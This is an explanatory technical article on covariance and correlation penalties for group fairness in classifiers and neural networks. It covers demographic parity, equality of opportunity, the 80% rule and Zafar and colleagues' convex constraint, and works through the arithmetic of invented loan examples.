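# Covariance and correlation penalties for group fairness in neural networks

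## Group fairness and what a training loss can measure

Group fairness requirements compare automated decisions across groups of people, such as women and men. Each requirement uses a group statistic, such as the share of members who get a loan or the share of good borrowers whom the lender turns away. To bring a model closer to such a requirement, developers can add a covariance penalty to the quantity that training minimises. This penalty grows with the covariance between the model's outputs and the protected characteristic. A correlation penalty divides that covariance by the product of the two variables' standard deviations. Both penalties are substitutes for the difference between the groups' statistics, which training cannot minimise directly.

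### Scores, decisions and training

A binary classifier sorts cases into two classes based on their features. For a loan application, the features x might be income, existing debt and home district, and the label y is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The model uses the features to compute a single real number, the score f(x). A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products. A neural network does this in several layers, with a non-linear function between them, and also outputs one number, the logit. The decision ŷ is 1 if the score is above a threshold, usually zero, and 0 otherwise. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) point out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that moving the threshold trades one kind of error for another. Lowering it gives fewer false negatives but more false positives.

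Training sets the weights by minimising a loss, a number that is large when the scores fit the labels badly. The usual loss converts the logit into a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), and takes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the true label. A logit of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, so the loss is 0.13 if the label is 1 and 2.13 if it is 0. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its slope, recomputes the slopes and repeats. The slopes must exist and not be zero, since otherwise there is no direction to move in.

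### Why leaving the attribute out is not enough

The sensitive attribute, z, is a protected characteristic such as sex, race or age. When z is binary, it is 1 for one group and 0 for the other. Keeping z out of the features does little to make a model fair, as a small invented example shows.

Suppose 200 people apply for loans, 100 from each group. In the group with z = 1, 80 live in district A and 20 in district B. In the group with z = 0, 20 live in A and 80 in B. In the past, clerks approved 30% of the first group and 60% of the second, regardless of district. District A therefore has 36 past approvals among its 100 applicants (24 from the first group and 12 from the second), and district B has 54. A model whose only feature is the district fits these labels best with probabilities of 0.36 and 0.54, which correspond to scores of −0.58 and 0.16. With the threshold at zero, it refuses everyone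 in A and approves everyone in B, so it approves 20% of the first group and 80% of the second. The difference between the groups is now 60 percentage points, up from 30 under the clerks, even though the model never had access to z.

Hardt and colleagues call leaving out the protected feature "fairness through unawareness" and attribute its failure to redundant encodings, which are other features that predict the protected one. These are common in real data. *Fairness in Deep Learning* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives ZIP codes and surnames as stand-ins for race, and the words of a text as a clue to its author's gender. Images may have no identifiable feature to remove. For example, a neural network can recognise a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, even though ophthalmologists find no cue to it there.

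### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and the 80% rule

Anti-discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact, and *Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2017) defines both for automated decisions. Disparate treatment occurs when a decision depends, even partly, on the person's sensitive attribute. Disparate impact occurs when outcomes disproportionately hurt or benefit people who share a value of that attribute. The district model has considerable disparate impact but involves no disparate treatment, because z is not among its inputs. If the lender corrected the impact by setting a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group, each decision would depend on z, which is disparate treatment. A fairness term in training can reduce disparate impact without disparate treatment, because training uses z but the finished model does not need it. This was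 part of the appeal of the covariance constraint that Zafar and colleagues placed on linear classifiers.

The best-known threshold for adverse impact comes from American employment practice. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (2024), generally regards a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer hires 60% of male applicants and 45% of female applicants, the ratio is 45/60, or 75%, and the employer fails the test. It would have to hire at least 48% of female applicants to pass. The threshold is a rule of thumb. Under the same guidelines, a smaller difference may still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on very few applicants.

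Researchers generalise this to the p%-rule. Writing r₁ and r₀ for the two groups' rates of positive decisions, the rule is

min(r₁/r₀, r₀/r₁) ≥ p/100.

The clerks in the loan example reach 50% on this scale, and the district model reaches 25%.

The legal standing of the 80% figure is now in doubt. In June 2026 the US Justice Department announced an opinion that the commission's guidelines on disparate-impact liability violate the Constitution. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the commission planned to rescind the interpretive part of the guidelines that contain the rule, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027. Rescission would not change the underlying statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which still allows a plaintiff to challenge a practice for its disparate impact and an employer to answer that the practice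 is job-related and a business necessity. The ratio's use as a measure of a model's behavior does not depend on the ratio's legal standing.

### Demographic parity and equality of opportunity

Demographic parity is the requirement that all groups receive positive decisions at the same rate:

P(ŷ = 1 | z = 1) = P(ŷ = 1 | z = 0).

The parity gap is the left side minus the right. Its estimate on a data set is the share of positive decisions in one group minus the share in the other. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) calls it the difference of demographic parity, or DDP. For the district model, the gap is 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60.

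The difference between two groups' rates and the ratio of those rates can give quite different impressions of the same model. *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics* (Yeh, Metevier and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of false positive rates of 0.02 and 0.01, which differ by only 0.01 but have a ratio of 0.5. The same arithmetic applies to any rate. One minus the ratio equals the difference divided by the larger rate, so the two measures disagree most when positive decisions are rare. Yeh and colleagues recommend the ratio unless the application gives a reason to prefer the difference. They also asked five groups of authors why they had trained with the difference, and all five answered that earlier papers had done so.

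Equality of opportunity brings in the true label. It requires that the groups have the same error rate among cases that share a given label. For cases with y = 1 this reads

P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, z = 1) = P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, z = 0),

so that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to. The corresponding condition for y = 0 equalises false positive rates. Hardt and colleagues reserve the name "equal opportunity" for the condition on y = 1, and call the two conditions together equalized odds.

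The appropriate criterion depends largely on whether one trusts the labels. In the loan example, the labels are the clerks' own past decisions. A model that reproduced those decisions perfectly would make no errors in either group, and would therefore satisfy equality of opportunity, while approving 30% of one group and 60% of the other. Equal error rates therefore don't protect against bias in the labels. Zafar and colleagues consider proportional outcomes attractive in this situation, though they assume that biased labels still carry some information about the true ones, since otherwise training on them would be pointless. Du and colleagues likewise consider parity useful where reliable labels are missing, and give employment, credit and criminal justice as examples.

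If the labels are trustworthy, parity is much harder to defend. Hardt and colleagues make two objections to it, both from earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others. First, a lender can satisfy parity by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and at random in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. This can happen without any ill will if there is little training data on the second group. Second, if the groups repay at different rates, parity rules out even a perfect predictor, which equality of opportunity always permits. Neither formula can determine whether a given set of labels records the truth or an old prejudice, so someone has to judge that.

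Four public data sets recur in experiments on these criteria. Adult has 45,222 people with 14 features, such as age and education. The target is whether a person's income exceeds $50,000, and the sensitive attribute is sex or race. Bank Marketing has 41,188 clients of a bank, and the target is whether the client subscribed to a term deposit. Zafar and colleagues use age as the sensitive attribute, comparing clients between 25 and 60 with all others. COMPAS is named after a risk-scoring tool in American courts and covers roughly 7,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida. The target is whether the person offended again within two years, and experiments usually compare African-American and Caucasian defendants. CelebA has about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, each with 40 yes-or-no tags. Experimenters pick one tag, such as smiling, as the target and generally use sex as the sensitive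 attribute.

### Why the parity gap cannot go into the loss

Adding the absolute value of the parity gap to the loss does not let gradient descent reduce the gap, because the gap has no useful gradient. In the district model, suppose we gradually lower district B's score from 0.16. The model still approves everyone in B at 0.10 and at 0.01, so the gap stays at −0.60. When the score reaches zero, all of B's applicants lose their approval at once and the gap jumps to 0. (The model now refuses everybody, which satisfies parity but makes the model useless.) The gap's slope with respect to B's score is therefore zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined.

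A realistic model has thousands of cases and many more weights, so the gap has many more jumps, each much smaller, wherever a case crosses the threshold. Between jumps the gap is still constant. The gradient is therefore zero for almost every setting of the weights, and it doesn't indicate whether a jump is near or in which direction it lies. *fairret* (2023), a paper on differentiable fairness penalties, attributes the problem to the threshold itself, which has zero gradient with respect to the score and a discontinuity at zero. Equality of opportunity has the same problem. *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* (2023) observes that fairness metrics are typically linear combinations of yes-or-no indicators, and all such metrics are flat between jumps. Zafar and colleagues found the same problem in the p%-rule, whose ratio does not change as long as every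 case stays on its own side of the boundary.

Plain classification error has the same defect, which is why training minimises a smooth loss instead of the number of mistakes. Fairness can be handled similarly with a surrogate, a smooth function φ of the score that replaces the yes-or-no decision. The parity gap then becomes the average of φ(f(x)) in one group minus its average in the other. Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025) list several surrogates from the literature in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*. The sigmoid is a smoothed step that stays between 0 and 1. The simplest choice, φ(f) = f, uses the raw score instead of approximating the step, and is the one that leads to covariance.

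### Covariance and correlation

Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. For each of N cases, take the deviation of z from its mean z̄ and the deviation of the score from its mean f̄, and multiply them. The covariance is the average of these products:

Cov(z, f) = (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)(f(xᵢ) − f̄).

It is positive if cases with a high z tend to have high scores, and negative if they tend to have low ones. Because the deviations of z sum to zero, f̄ contributes nothing to the total, and one can drop it:

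Cov(z, f) = (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) f(xᵢ).

For a binary attribute there is a more telling form. Let N₁ and N₀ be the sizes of the two groups. Each member of the group with z = 1 has a deviation of N₀/N, and each member of the other group has −N₁/N. Putting these into the sum gives

Cov(z, f) = (N₀N₁/N²) × (mean score where z = 1 − mean score where z = 0).

Khatti and colleagues state as a theorem that the covariance equals the parity gap, with the raw score as surrogate, times a constant that depends only on the group sizes. In the district model the mean scores are −0.43 and 0.01 and the constant is 1/4, so the covariance is −0.11. If B's score falls by 0.1, the covariance moves 0.015 towards zero wherever B's score starts, including the whole range over which the parity gap did not change.

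The size of a covariance depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the covariance, yet with the threshold at zero it changes no decision. Correlation removes the scale by dividing by the two standard deviations, where a standard deviation is the square root of the average squared deviation from the mean:

Corr(z, f) = Cov(z, f) / (sd(z) × sd(f)).

The result always lies between −1 and 1, and it is undefined if all the scores are equal. For the district model, the standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.37, and the correlation is −0.60. It would be −0.60 for any two scores as long as B's was higher, because with only two distinct scores the size of the correlation depends only on who lives where. The gradient of a correlation penalty would therefore be zero for this model, though adding a second feature that varied within the districts would be enough to make it nonzero.

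## The original convex constraint on linear classifiers

Zafar and colleagues proposed covariance as a training constraint in a 2015 preprint, published a revised paper in 2017 and followed it with a longer journal article in 2019. Their method keeps the classifier's usual loss but requires the covariance between the sensitive attribute and the signed distance to the decision boundary to stay between −c and c, where the developer chooses c before training. In the preprint, they applied the constraint to logistic regression and support vector machines, with the stated aim of producing classifiers with fairness guarantees. However, the guarantee that the constraint provides applies to the optimisation, not to the classifier's decisions.

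### From distance to a weighted sum of features

A linear classifier's decision boundary is the set of cases with a score of zero, which is a line if there are two features and a plane if there are three. The score is f(x) = θᵀx, shorthand for θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …, where θ is the list of weights. One feature always equals 1, so its weight acts as a constant. The sign of the score gives the side of the boundary, and its size is proportional to the distance. (The true distance is the score divided by the length of θ. Zafar and colleagues leave out this division, which would spoil the argument for convexity below.)

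The covariance is the sum given earlier, without the mean score, which drops out because the deviations of z sum to zero:

Cov(z, f) = (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) f(xᵢ).

For a linear classifier f(xᵢ) is θᵀxᵢ. The weights are the same in every term of the sum, so they come out too:

Cov(z, f) = θᵀu, where u = (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) xᵢ.

The vector u contains each feature's covariance with z. It depends only on the data, so a developer can compute it once before training. The entry for the constant feature is zero.

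In the loan example, let the district feature be 0 for A and 1 for B. In the group with z = 1, 20% live in district B, compared with 80% of the other group, so the entry in u is 1/4 × (0.20 − 0.80) = −0.15. The model's weight on this feature is 0.74, the difference between its scores for the two districts, and the covariance is 0.74 × (−0.15) = −0.11, as before. If c is zero and the district is the only feature, the weight must be zero and every applicant gets the same score.

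Adding a second feature gives the model more freedom. Suppose that applicants with z = 1 have spent 8 years in their current job on average, and the others 6. This feature's entry in u is 1/4 × 2 = 0.5. Let θ_B be the weight on the district and θ_T the weight on a year in the job. Zero covariance then requires −0.15θ_B + 0.5θ_T = 0, or θ_T = 0.3θ_B. The model may still favour district B, as long as each year in the job counts 0.3 times as much as living there. If the group with z = 0 had the longer job tenure instead, the two weights would need opposite signs, so a model that favoured district B would have to count long employment against applicants. Because the constraint applies to the sum over all features, it can push the weight of a single feature in a direction that is hard to defend to the people affected.

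Geometrically, zero covariance means that θ is perpendicular to u. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) uses this to eliminate a closely related linear constraint on error rates before training. The method solves the constraint equation for one weight and substitutes the result into the model. In the loan example, this leaves a single feature, the district plus 0.3 times the years in the job, whose covariance with z is zero. An ordinary training routine can then fit this feature's weight without a constraint.

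### Why the constraint is convex

A set of weight vectors is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. If θ_a and θ_b both satisfy the constraint, their covariances lie between −c and c. For any t between 0 and 1, the average tθ_a + (1 − t)θ_b has covariance t(θ_aᵀu) + (1 − t)(θ_bᵀu). This lies between the two original covariances, so it also lies between −c and c. The permitted weights, which fill the space between two parallel planes, therefore form a convex set.

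The losses of both kinds of classifier are convex functions of the weights. Logistic regression uses the logarithmic loss described earlier. A support vector machine, or SVM, minimises

‖θ‖² + C Σ ξᵢ,

where ξᵢ is the amount by which case i falls short of a score of 1 on its correct side (or −1, for a negative label), and C sets how much these shortfalls count. Its training problem already contains linear inequalities, and the covariance bound adds two more. When a convex function has a local minimum over a convex set, that minimum is also the global one, so a standard solver that stops improving has found the best permitted weights.

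This argument depends on the score being linear in the weights. The deviation zᵢ − z̄ is positive for one group and negative for the other, so a curved surrogate would make one group's terms in the sum convex and the other's concave. *Fairness-aware Classification* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2018) describes the same difficulty for a two-sided bound on the parity gap. A single curved surrogate makes one side convex and the other concave, so the paper uses a convex surrogate for one side and a concave surrogate for the other. The covariance constraint can use the same linear function for both sides because a linear function is both convex and concave.

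Bounding the parity gap itself is much harder. Deza, Gómez and Atamtürk (2024), in *Fair and Accurate Regression*, state that the exact problem is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently. An exact solver gives each case a yes-or-no variable for its decision and searches over the combinations. The usual shortcut of first letting these variables take fractional values doesn't help here, because setting them all to 1/2 makes the variables satisfy parity exactly whatever the weights are, so the fairness requirement has no effect.

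Convexity lets a solver find the lowest loss for a given c. Any weights with a lower loss must break the bound, so their covariance is larger in size than c. The solution is therefore Pareto optimal, meaning nobody can reduce the loss without accepting more covariance. The global minimum of any constrained problem has this property, but convexity lets the solver reach it. Convexity also means that as c falls towards zero, the lowest achievable loss rises at a steady or increasing rate, so removing the last bit of covariance usually adds the most loss.

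The optimality is between training loss and covariance. Another model could still make fewer errors and have a smaller parity gap.

### Two ways to set the trade-off

The first formulation fixes the covariance and asks for the best fit:

minimise L(θ) subject to −c ≤ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) θᵀxᵢ ≤ c,

where L is the total training loss. A value of c means little by itself, because it depends on the scale of the scores. In their experiments, Zafar and colleagues first trained the unconstrained model, measured its covariance and then set c to a fraction of that, between 1 and 0.

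The same formulation handles attributes with more than two values. For race, the developer creates one yes-or-no variable per category and bounds the covariance for each. For sex and race together, Zafar and colleagues suggest a separate bound for each combination, because a model could otherwise balance its scores by sex and by race separately and still disadvantage Black women, for example. The constraint works less well for small groups. In the Adult dataset, the race category "Other" has only 353 people, too few to estimate the covariance well, and the constrained classifiers did not reach equal rates for it.

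The second formulation fixes the loss and asks for the smallest covariance:

minimise |(1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) θᵀxᵢ| subject to L(θ) ≤ (1 + γ) L(θ*),

where θ* is the unconstrained model's weights. With γ = 0.05, training may raise the loss by up to 5%. The motive is the "business necessity" defence in American discrimination law. On Zafar and colleagues' reading, an employer who relies on it must cause the least disparate impact possible at the level of performance the business needs. The employer sets that level through γ, and training finds the lowest covariance compatible with it. This problem is convex too, and it traces out the same curve of loss against covariance as the first.

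Zafar and colleagues present γ = 0 as a way to get the most fairness with no loss of accuracy. In practice it usually returns the unconstrained model, because only one set of weights normally reaches the minimum loss in logistic regression with many more cases than features. The cap also applies to the loss, which accuracy does not have to follow exactly.

A stricter variant gives every person a cap of their own:

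Lᵢ(θ) ≤ (1 + γᵢ) Lᵢ(θ*) for each i.

Suppose an applicant has a positive label and the unconstrained model gives that label a probability of 0.61, for a loss of 0.5. With γᵢ = 0.2, the loss may rise to 0.6, so the probability cannot fall below 0.55. With γᵢ = 0, it cannot fall at all. For an applicant with a negative label, the same cap limits how far the probability of a refusal can fall, so a developer would want to choose carefully which applicants to apply it to.

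Results on the Bank data motivated this variant. Under the first formulation, the classifiers reduced disparate impact only by withdrawing positive predictions from clients under 25 or over 60, who had the higher rate. A bank looking for new subscribers would rather not lose clients it has already identified as likely to subscribe. Zafar and colleagues therefore required the model to keep a positive score for everyone in the favoured group who already had one. The model then had to add positive predictions in both groups to close the gap, which reduced accuracy more for the same degree of parity.

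### The synthetic experiment

To show how the constraint changes a decision boundary, Zafar and colleagues generated 4,000 points with two features each, and each point was equally likely to be labelled positive or negative. They drew positive cases from a Gaussian centred on (2, 2) and negative cases from one centred on (−2, −2). To assign the sensitive attribute z, they rotated each point by an angle φ and made z = 1 more likely the more the rotated point resembled a positive case, so a small angle ties the attribute closely to the label. They trained logistic regression without the constraint and then with two successively smaller values of c.

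| Angle φ | Model | Accuracy | Positive decisions, z = 0 | Positive decisions, z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π/4 | Unconstrained | 87% | 33% | 74% |
| π/4 | Larger c | 82% | 44% | 62% |
| π/4 | Smaller c | 74% | 50% | 51% |
| π/8 | Unconstrained | 87% | 21% | 87% |
| π/8 | Larger c | 71% | 38% | 62% |
| π/8 | Smaller c | 60% | 47% | 46% |

The constraint rotated the boundary, more so for the smaller c and the smaller angle φ. This happens because zero covariance requires θ to be perpendicular to u, the vector from one group's average features to the other's. The boundary is also perpendicular to θ, so it must run parallel to the line joining the two group averages. When φ is π/8, that line has nearly the same direction as the line joining the average positive case to the average negative one. The constrained boundary therefore barely separates the labels, and accuracy drops to 60%, compared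 with 50% for random guessing.

When Zafar and colleagues instead minimised covariance while protecting the people with z = 1 who already had positive decisions, the boundary shifted as well as rotated, which kept those people on the positive side.

The constraint also works for classifiers with curved boundaries if they use a kernel. A kernel SVM in effect maps the features into a space with many more dimensions and draws a flat boundary there. It never computes the mapping. A kernel function k(xᵢ, xⱼ) measures the similarity of two cases, and the score is

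f(xᵢ) = Σⱼ αⱼ yⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ),

with labels yⱼ of 1 or −1. Training chooses the numbers αⱼ. The score is linear in them, so the covariance bound is linear too and the problem stays convex.

Zafar and colleagues tested this version on 4,000 more points, with two clusters per class. The unconstrained SVM was 94% accurate. With c = 0 and φ = π/4, accuracy was 83% and the groups' rates of positive decisions were 55% and 57%. With φ = π/8, accuracy was 56% and the rates were 45% for z = 0 and 37% for z = 1. The unconstrained model had favoured the group with z = 1 by 74 percentage points, so the constraint with φ = π/8 overshot, leaving a gap of 8 points in favour of the group with z = 0.

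### Using the attribute only in training

The sensitive attribute enters the constraint only through u. Once θ is trained, decisions depend only on the applicant's features, so two applicants with identical features get the same decision regardless of group.

If z were itself a feature, its entry in u would be its own variance, which is 0.25 in the loan example. The model could then keep its weight of 0.74 on district B and reach zero covariance by adding 0.44 to the score of everyone with z = 1, since 0.44 × 0.25 = 0.11. This is equivalent to lowering the threshold for that group, which is disparate treatment. Without z, the model has to change its weights on the other features to reach zero covariance.

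This rules out disparate treatment only in a narrow sense. Zafar and colleagues note that the legal doctrine also covers intentionally disadvantaging a group through a correlated feature, such as neighbourhood in redlining. They set intent aside and consider only explicit use of the attribute.

Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, had earlier added a penalty to logistic regression based on the mutual information between the decision and the sensitive attribute, a quantity that is zero only when the two are independent. Their model has separate weights for each group, so it does need the applicant's group at decision time.

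### The link to rates of positive decisions

Neither the derivation nor the convexity argument establishes what parity gap a given c will produce. In the 2017 paper, Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that the relation between the covariance threshold and the p%-rule "is only empirically observed". On the Adult and Bank datasets, the percentage on the rule rose as covariance fell, reaching roughly 100% at zero covariance. They considered an exact mapping hard to derive because it depends on the classifier and the data. In the 2019 article, they acknowledge this again, call covariance a proxy and include a counterexample. By then, Zhang and colleagues had criticised the method for not showing how its constraint relates to established fairness notions, which are what people care about.

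The district model shows how loose the relation can be. Under the first formulation, its weight on district B can be at most c/0.15. As c falls from 0.11 to about 0.061, the weight shrinks but B's score stays above zero, so the model stays at 25% on the p%-rule. Just below 0.061, B's score turns negative and the model rejects everyone. With more features the change would be more gradual, but c alone would still not determine the rates.

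More recent theory gives a better reason for choosing covariance, at least for very flexible models. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, ask when minimising a smooth objective leads to the same decisions as minimising the exact one, a weighted sum of error rate and parity gap. They take Zafar and colleagues' logistic regression as a worked case, with the covariance multiplied by a weight λ and added to the loss. Consider everyone with the same features. Let q be the share of them with a positive label and s the share with z = 1, and suppose the group with z = 1 is the favoured one. These people add their loss plus λ(s − z̄)f to the objective. If the model is free to give them any score f, setting the slope to zero gives

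σ(f) = q − λ(s − z̄).

The decision is positive when the right-hand side exceeds 1/2, and this rule is also optimal for the exact objective. With z̄ = 0.5, λ = 0.5 and q = 0.6, the right-hand side is 0.45 for people whose features suggest the favoured group (s = 0.8), so they are refused. It is 0.75 for people with s = 0.2, so they are approved.

The result holds only if λ is small enough. In this example, λ = 2 lowers the first value to 0, which no finite score can produce, and for any larger λ the objective falls without limit as the score goes to minus infinity. Song and colleagues therefore restrict their theorem to values of λ for which a minimum exists. They also assume that the model can represent any function of the features and that the data are unlimited. A linear classifier may be unable to represent the optimal rule, and even a model that follows it exactly can have a large parity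 gap if λ is small.

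## From a constraint to a loss term in a neural network

Neural networks usually train by plain gradient descent, which has no built-in way to keep a quantity within a bound. Developers therefore move the covariance out of the constraint and into the loss, a rewriting that Zafar and colleagues had already mentioned for their own method. The penalised objective is

J(θ) = (1/N) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ |Cov(z, f)|,

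where L is the predictive loss on one case and λ, the penalty weight, sets how much fairness counts against fit. Some versions use the square, λ Cov(z, f)², instead of the absolute value.

### What the move gives up

Under the constraint, the developer chose c and the solver kept the covariance within it. The penalty instead adds λ to the loss for each unit of covariance, so training removes covariance only while doing so raises the predictive loss by less than λ per unit. The developer finds out how much covariance is left only after training. Bendekgey and Sudderth (2021), in *Scalable and Stable Surrogates for Flexible Classifiers with Fairness Constraints*, point out that a local minimum of the penalised objective is also a local solution to the constrained problem whose bound equals the remaining covariance. They add that every bound has a matching λ, which is true of convex problems.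 In a network, however, the curve of loss against covariance can have a non-convex section where no λ makes training settle.

The training problem is also no longer convex, because a network's score is not linear in its weights. For the same reason, the covariance no longer has the form θᵀu, where u is a vector the developer can compute before training. Two runs with the same λ but different random starting weights can end with different losses and covariances, and neither result is guaranteed to be the best available. Bendekgey and Sudderth accept this as a general problem of deep learning, and report that their networks were still flexible enough to reach good trade-offs.

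Finally, each training step uses a minibatch instead of the full data set. A minibatch is a small random sample of perhaps 64 cases, so the covariance computed from it is only an estimate.

### Covariance as a difference of means

With a binary attribute, as shown earlier, the covariance is the difference between the groups' mean scores times a constant that depends only on the group sizes. If p is the share of cases with z = 1, and m₁ and m₀ are the two means, this reads

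Cov(z, f) = p(1−p)(m₁ − m₀).

Nothing here depends on how the model computes its scores, so the identity holds for a network as well as for a linear classifier.

The factor p(1−p) is largest, at 1/4, when the groups are equal in size. For the race category "Other" in the Adult data, which contains under 1% of the people, it is 0.0077. A given difference in mean scores then produces a covariance 32 times smaller than it would between equal groups, so the same λ does far less to remove the difference. *Fairness-Aware Online Meta-learning* (Zhao, Chen and Thuraisingham, 2021) divides the covariance by p(1−p), which leaves the difference in means. The penalty for a given difference then no longer depends on group size, although the mean of a few hundred scores is noisier to train on.

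### The push on each score

If one score f(xᵢ) changes by a small amount, the covariance changes by (zᵢ − z̄)/N times that amount. The slope of the penalty with respect to the score is therefore

∂(λ|Cov|)/∂f(xᵢ) = λ · sign(Cov) · (zᵢ − z̄)/N,

where sign(Cov) is 1 for a positive covariance and −1 for a negative one. The size of the score does not appear on the right-hand side. Every member of a group gets the same push, whether their score is just above the threshold or very far from it.

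Suppose four people with z = 1 have scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2, and four with z = 0 have scores of 1, −1, −2 and −2. The group means are 0 and −1, so the covariance is 1/4 × 1 = 0.25. Two people in the first group and one in the second have positive scores, so the parity gap is 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25. The two figures match by coincidence, since only the covariance depends on the scale of the scores. The deviation zᵢ − z̄ is 1/2 or −1/2 and N is 8, so the slope is λ/16 for each score in the first group and −λ/16 for each in the second. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so it lowers the first group's scores and raises the second's.

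If the scores could move freely, a shift of 0.5 in each group would bring the covariance to zero. No score would cross the threshold, so the parity gap would still be 0.25. Raising one score in the second group from −1 to above zero would close the gap, but the penalty cannot single out that score.

The predictive loss counteracts the penalty, with a slope for one case of (σ(f) − y)/N, which shrinks as the model assigns more probability to the correct label. For the person with a score of 2, if the true label is positive, the slope is (0.88 − 1)/8 = −0.015. The penalty's slope, λ/16, is larger in magnitude once λ exceeds 0.24, and training then lowers a score that already gave the correct prediction.

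In practice scores do not move freely, because all cases share the network's weights. Wang, Wang and Liu (2022), in *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints*, work out how the push on one case carries over to another. In their first-order approximation, a push on case i moves the score of case j in proportion to

(zᵢ − z̄) Θ(xᵢ, xⱼ), where Θ(xᵢ, xⱼ) = Σₖ (∂f(xᵢ)/∂θₖ)(∂f(xⱼ)/∂θₖ).

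Θ is the neural tangent kernel. It is large when the same weights strongly affect both scores, so it measures how similar the two cases are to the network. The penalty therefore moves a person's score with those of the group their features resemble, whichever group they belong to. In the loan example, the penalty raises scores in district A, where most applicants with z = 1 live, and lowers them in district B. The scores of the 20 applicants with z = 1 who live in B also fall, even though the penalty is meant to help their group.

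### Logit, probability or hidden layer

The distance to a neural network's decision boundary is hard to compute because the boundary is curved. Penalties for networks therefore replace the signed distance in the original constraint with a quantity the network already computes. Bendekgey and Sudderth analyse penalties that use the logit f. *Say No to the Discrimination* (2020), a paper on neural networks for graphs such as social networks, uses the predicted probability σ(f).

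The choice changes the push. With the probability, the slope gains a factor of σ(f)(1 − σ(f)), which is 1/4 at the threshold and falls towards zero on both sides. In the eight-person example, the sizes are:

| Score | Push with the logit | Push with the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | λ/16 | λ/64 |
| 1 or −1 | λ/16 | λ/81 |
| 2 or −2 | λ/16 | λ/152 |
| 6 or −6 | λ/16 | about λ/6,500 |

The probability version acts mainly on people near the threshold, whose decisions are the easiest to change, but it has almost no effect on confident predictions. It also needs a different λ, because the groups' mean probabilities of 0.50 and 0.31 give a covariance of 0.048, about a fifth of the value for the logit.

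A developer can also apply the penalty further back, to the units h₁, h₂, … of the last hidden layer. The logit is a weighted sum of these units plus a constant, so

Cov(z, f) = Σⱼ wⱼ Cov(z, hⱼ).

If every unit has zero covariance with z, the logit does too, whatever the output weights are. Requiring this of every unit is stricter than necessary, since covariances of opposite sign could also cancel in the weighted sum. The penalty can also fall without any change in the scores, because halving the hidden values and doubling the output weights halves every covariance but leaves the logit the same. Dividing each covariance by the standard deviations of the unit and z would prevent this.

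### Signed, absolute or squared

The signed penalty is λ Cov(z, f), with the groups labelled so that the unconstrained model's covariance is positive. Its gradient with respect to f is constant, so it keeps favouring a lower covariance even after the covariance turns negative. Bendekgey and Sudderth want this behaviour because a model may need a negative covariance before its parity gap is small enough. They increase λ and monitor the parity gap in the model's decisions instead of the covariance. The penalty has no lower bound, so training can diverge.

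The absolute value removes that risk by reversing the push when the covariance crosses zero. The push keeps its full size until then, so a large enough λ can hold the covariance at zero, but with a fixed step size the covariance tends to jump back and forth across zero.

Squaring the covariance makes the penalty smoother. Its slope becomes 2λ Cov(z, f)(zᵢ − z̄)/N, which in the example is λ/32 at a covariance of 0.25 and λ/320 at 0.025. Because the slope shrinks with the covariance, training usually stops with a small covariance remaining. The squared penalty is also more sensitive to scale, since doubling every score quadruples it.

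### Estimating the penalty from minibatches

For a minibatch B of M cases, the natural estimate of the covariance is

Ĉ = (1/M) Σ_{i∈B} (zᵢ − z̄) f(xᵢ),

where z̄ comes from the full training set. With z̄ fixed, each case contributes a term that does not depend on who else is in the batch. The average of Ĉ over all possible batches is then exactly the full-data covariance, and the same goes for its gradient. The signed penalty is therefore unbiased at any batch size. Bendekgey and Sudderth use the equivalent form for the difference in means, weighting each score by 1/p or −1/(1−p) with p again taken from the full data. They note that this works for demographic parity and equality of opportunity because both break up into sums over cases, and that it fails for criteria such as mutual information.

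Taking the difference between the batch's own group means is riskier, because the difference is undefined when a group is missing from the batch. At a batch size of 64, about 61% of random batches from Adult would contain nobody from the category "Other". With fixed proportions, such a batch adds nothing for that group.

Squaring spoils the unbiasedness. For any random quantity, the mean of the square is the square of the mean plus the variance, so

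E[Ĉ²] = Cov(z, f)² + Var(Ĉ).

In the eight-person example, the terms (zᵢ − z̄)f(xᵢ) have a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.5625. For batches of four drawn with replacement, Var(Ĉ) is 0.5625/4 = 0.141. The average squared estimate is 0.0625 + 0.141 = 0.203, more than three times the true value of 0.0625. At a batch size of 64, the average would exceed the true value by 0.009, or 14%.

The excess also changes what the network learns. With equal groups, (zᵢ − z̄)² is always 1/4, and the expected penalty works out to

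E[Ĉ²] = (1 − 1/M) Cov(z, f)² + E[f²]/(4M).

The last term penalises large scores in both groups, even when the covariance is zero. Changing the batch size therefore changes the objective.

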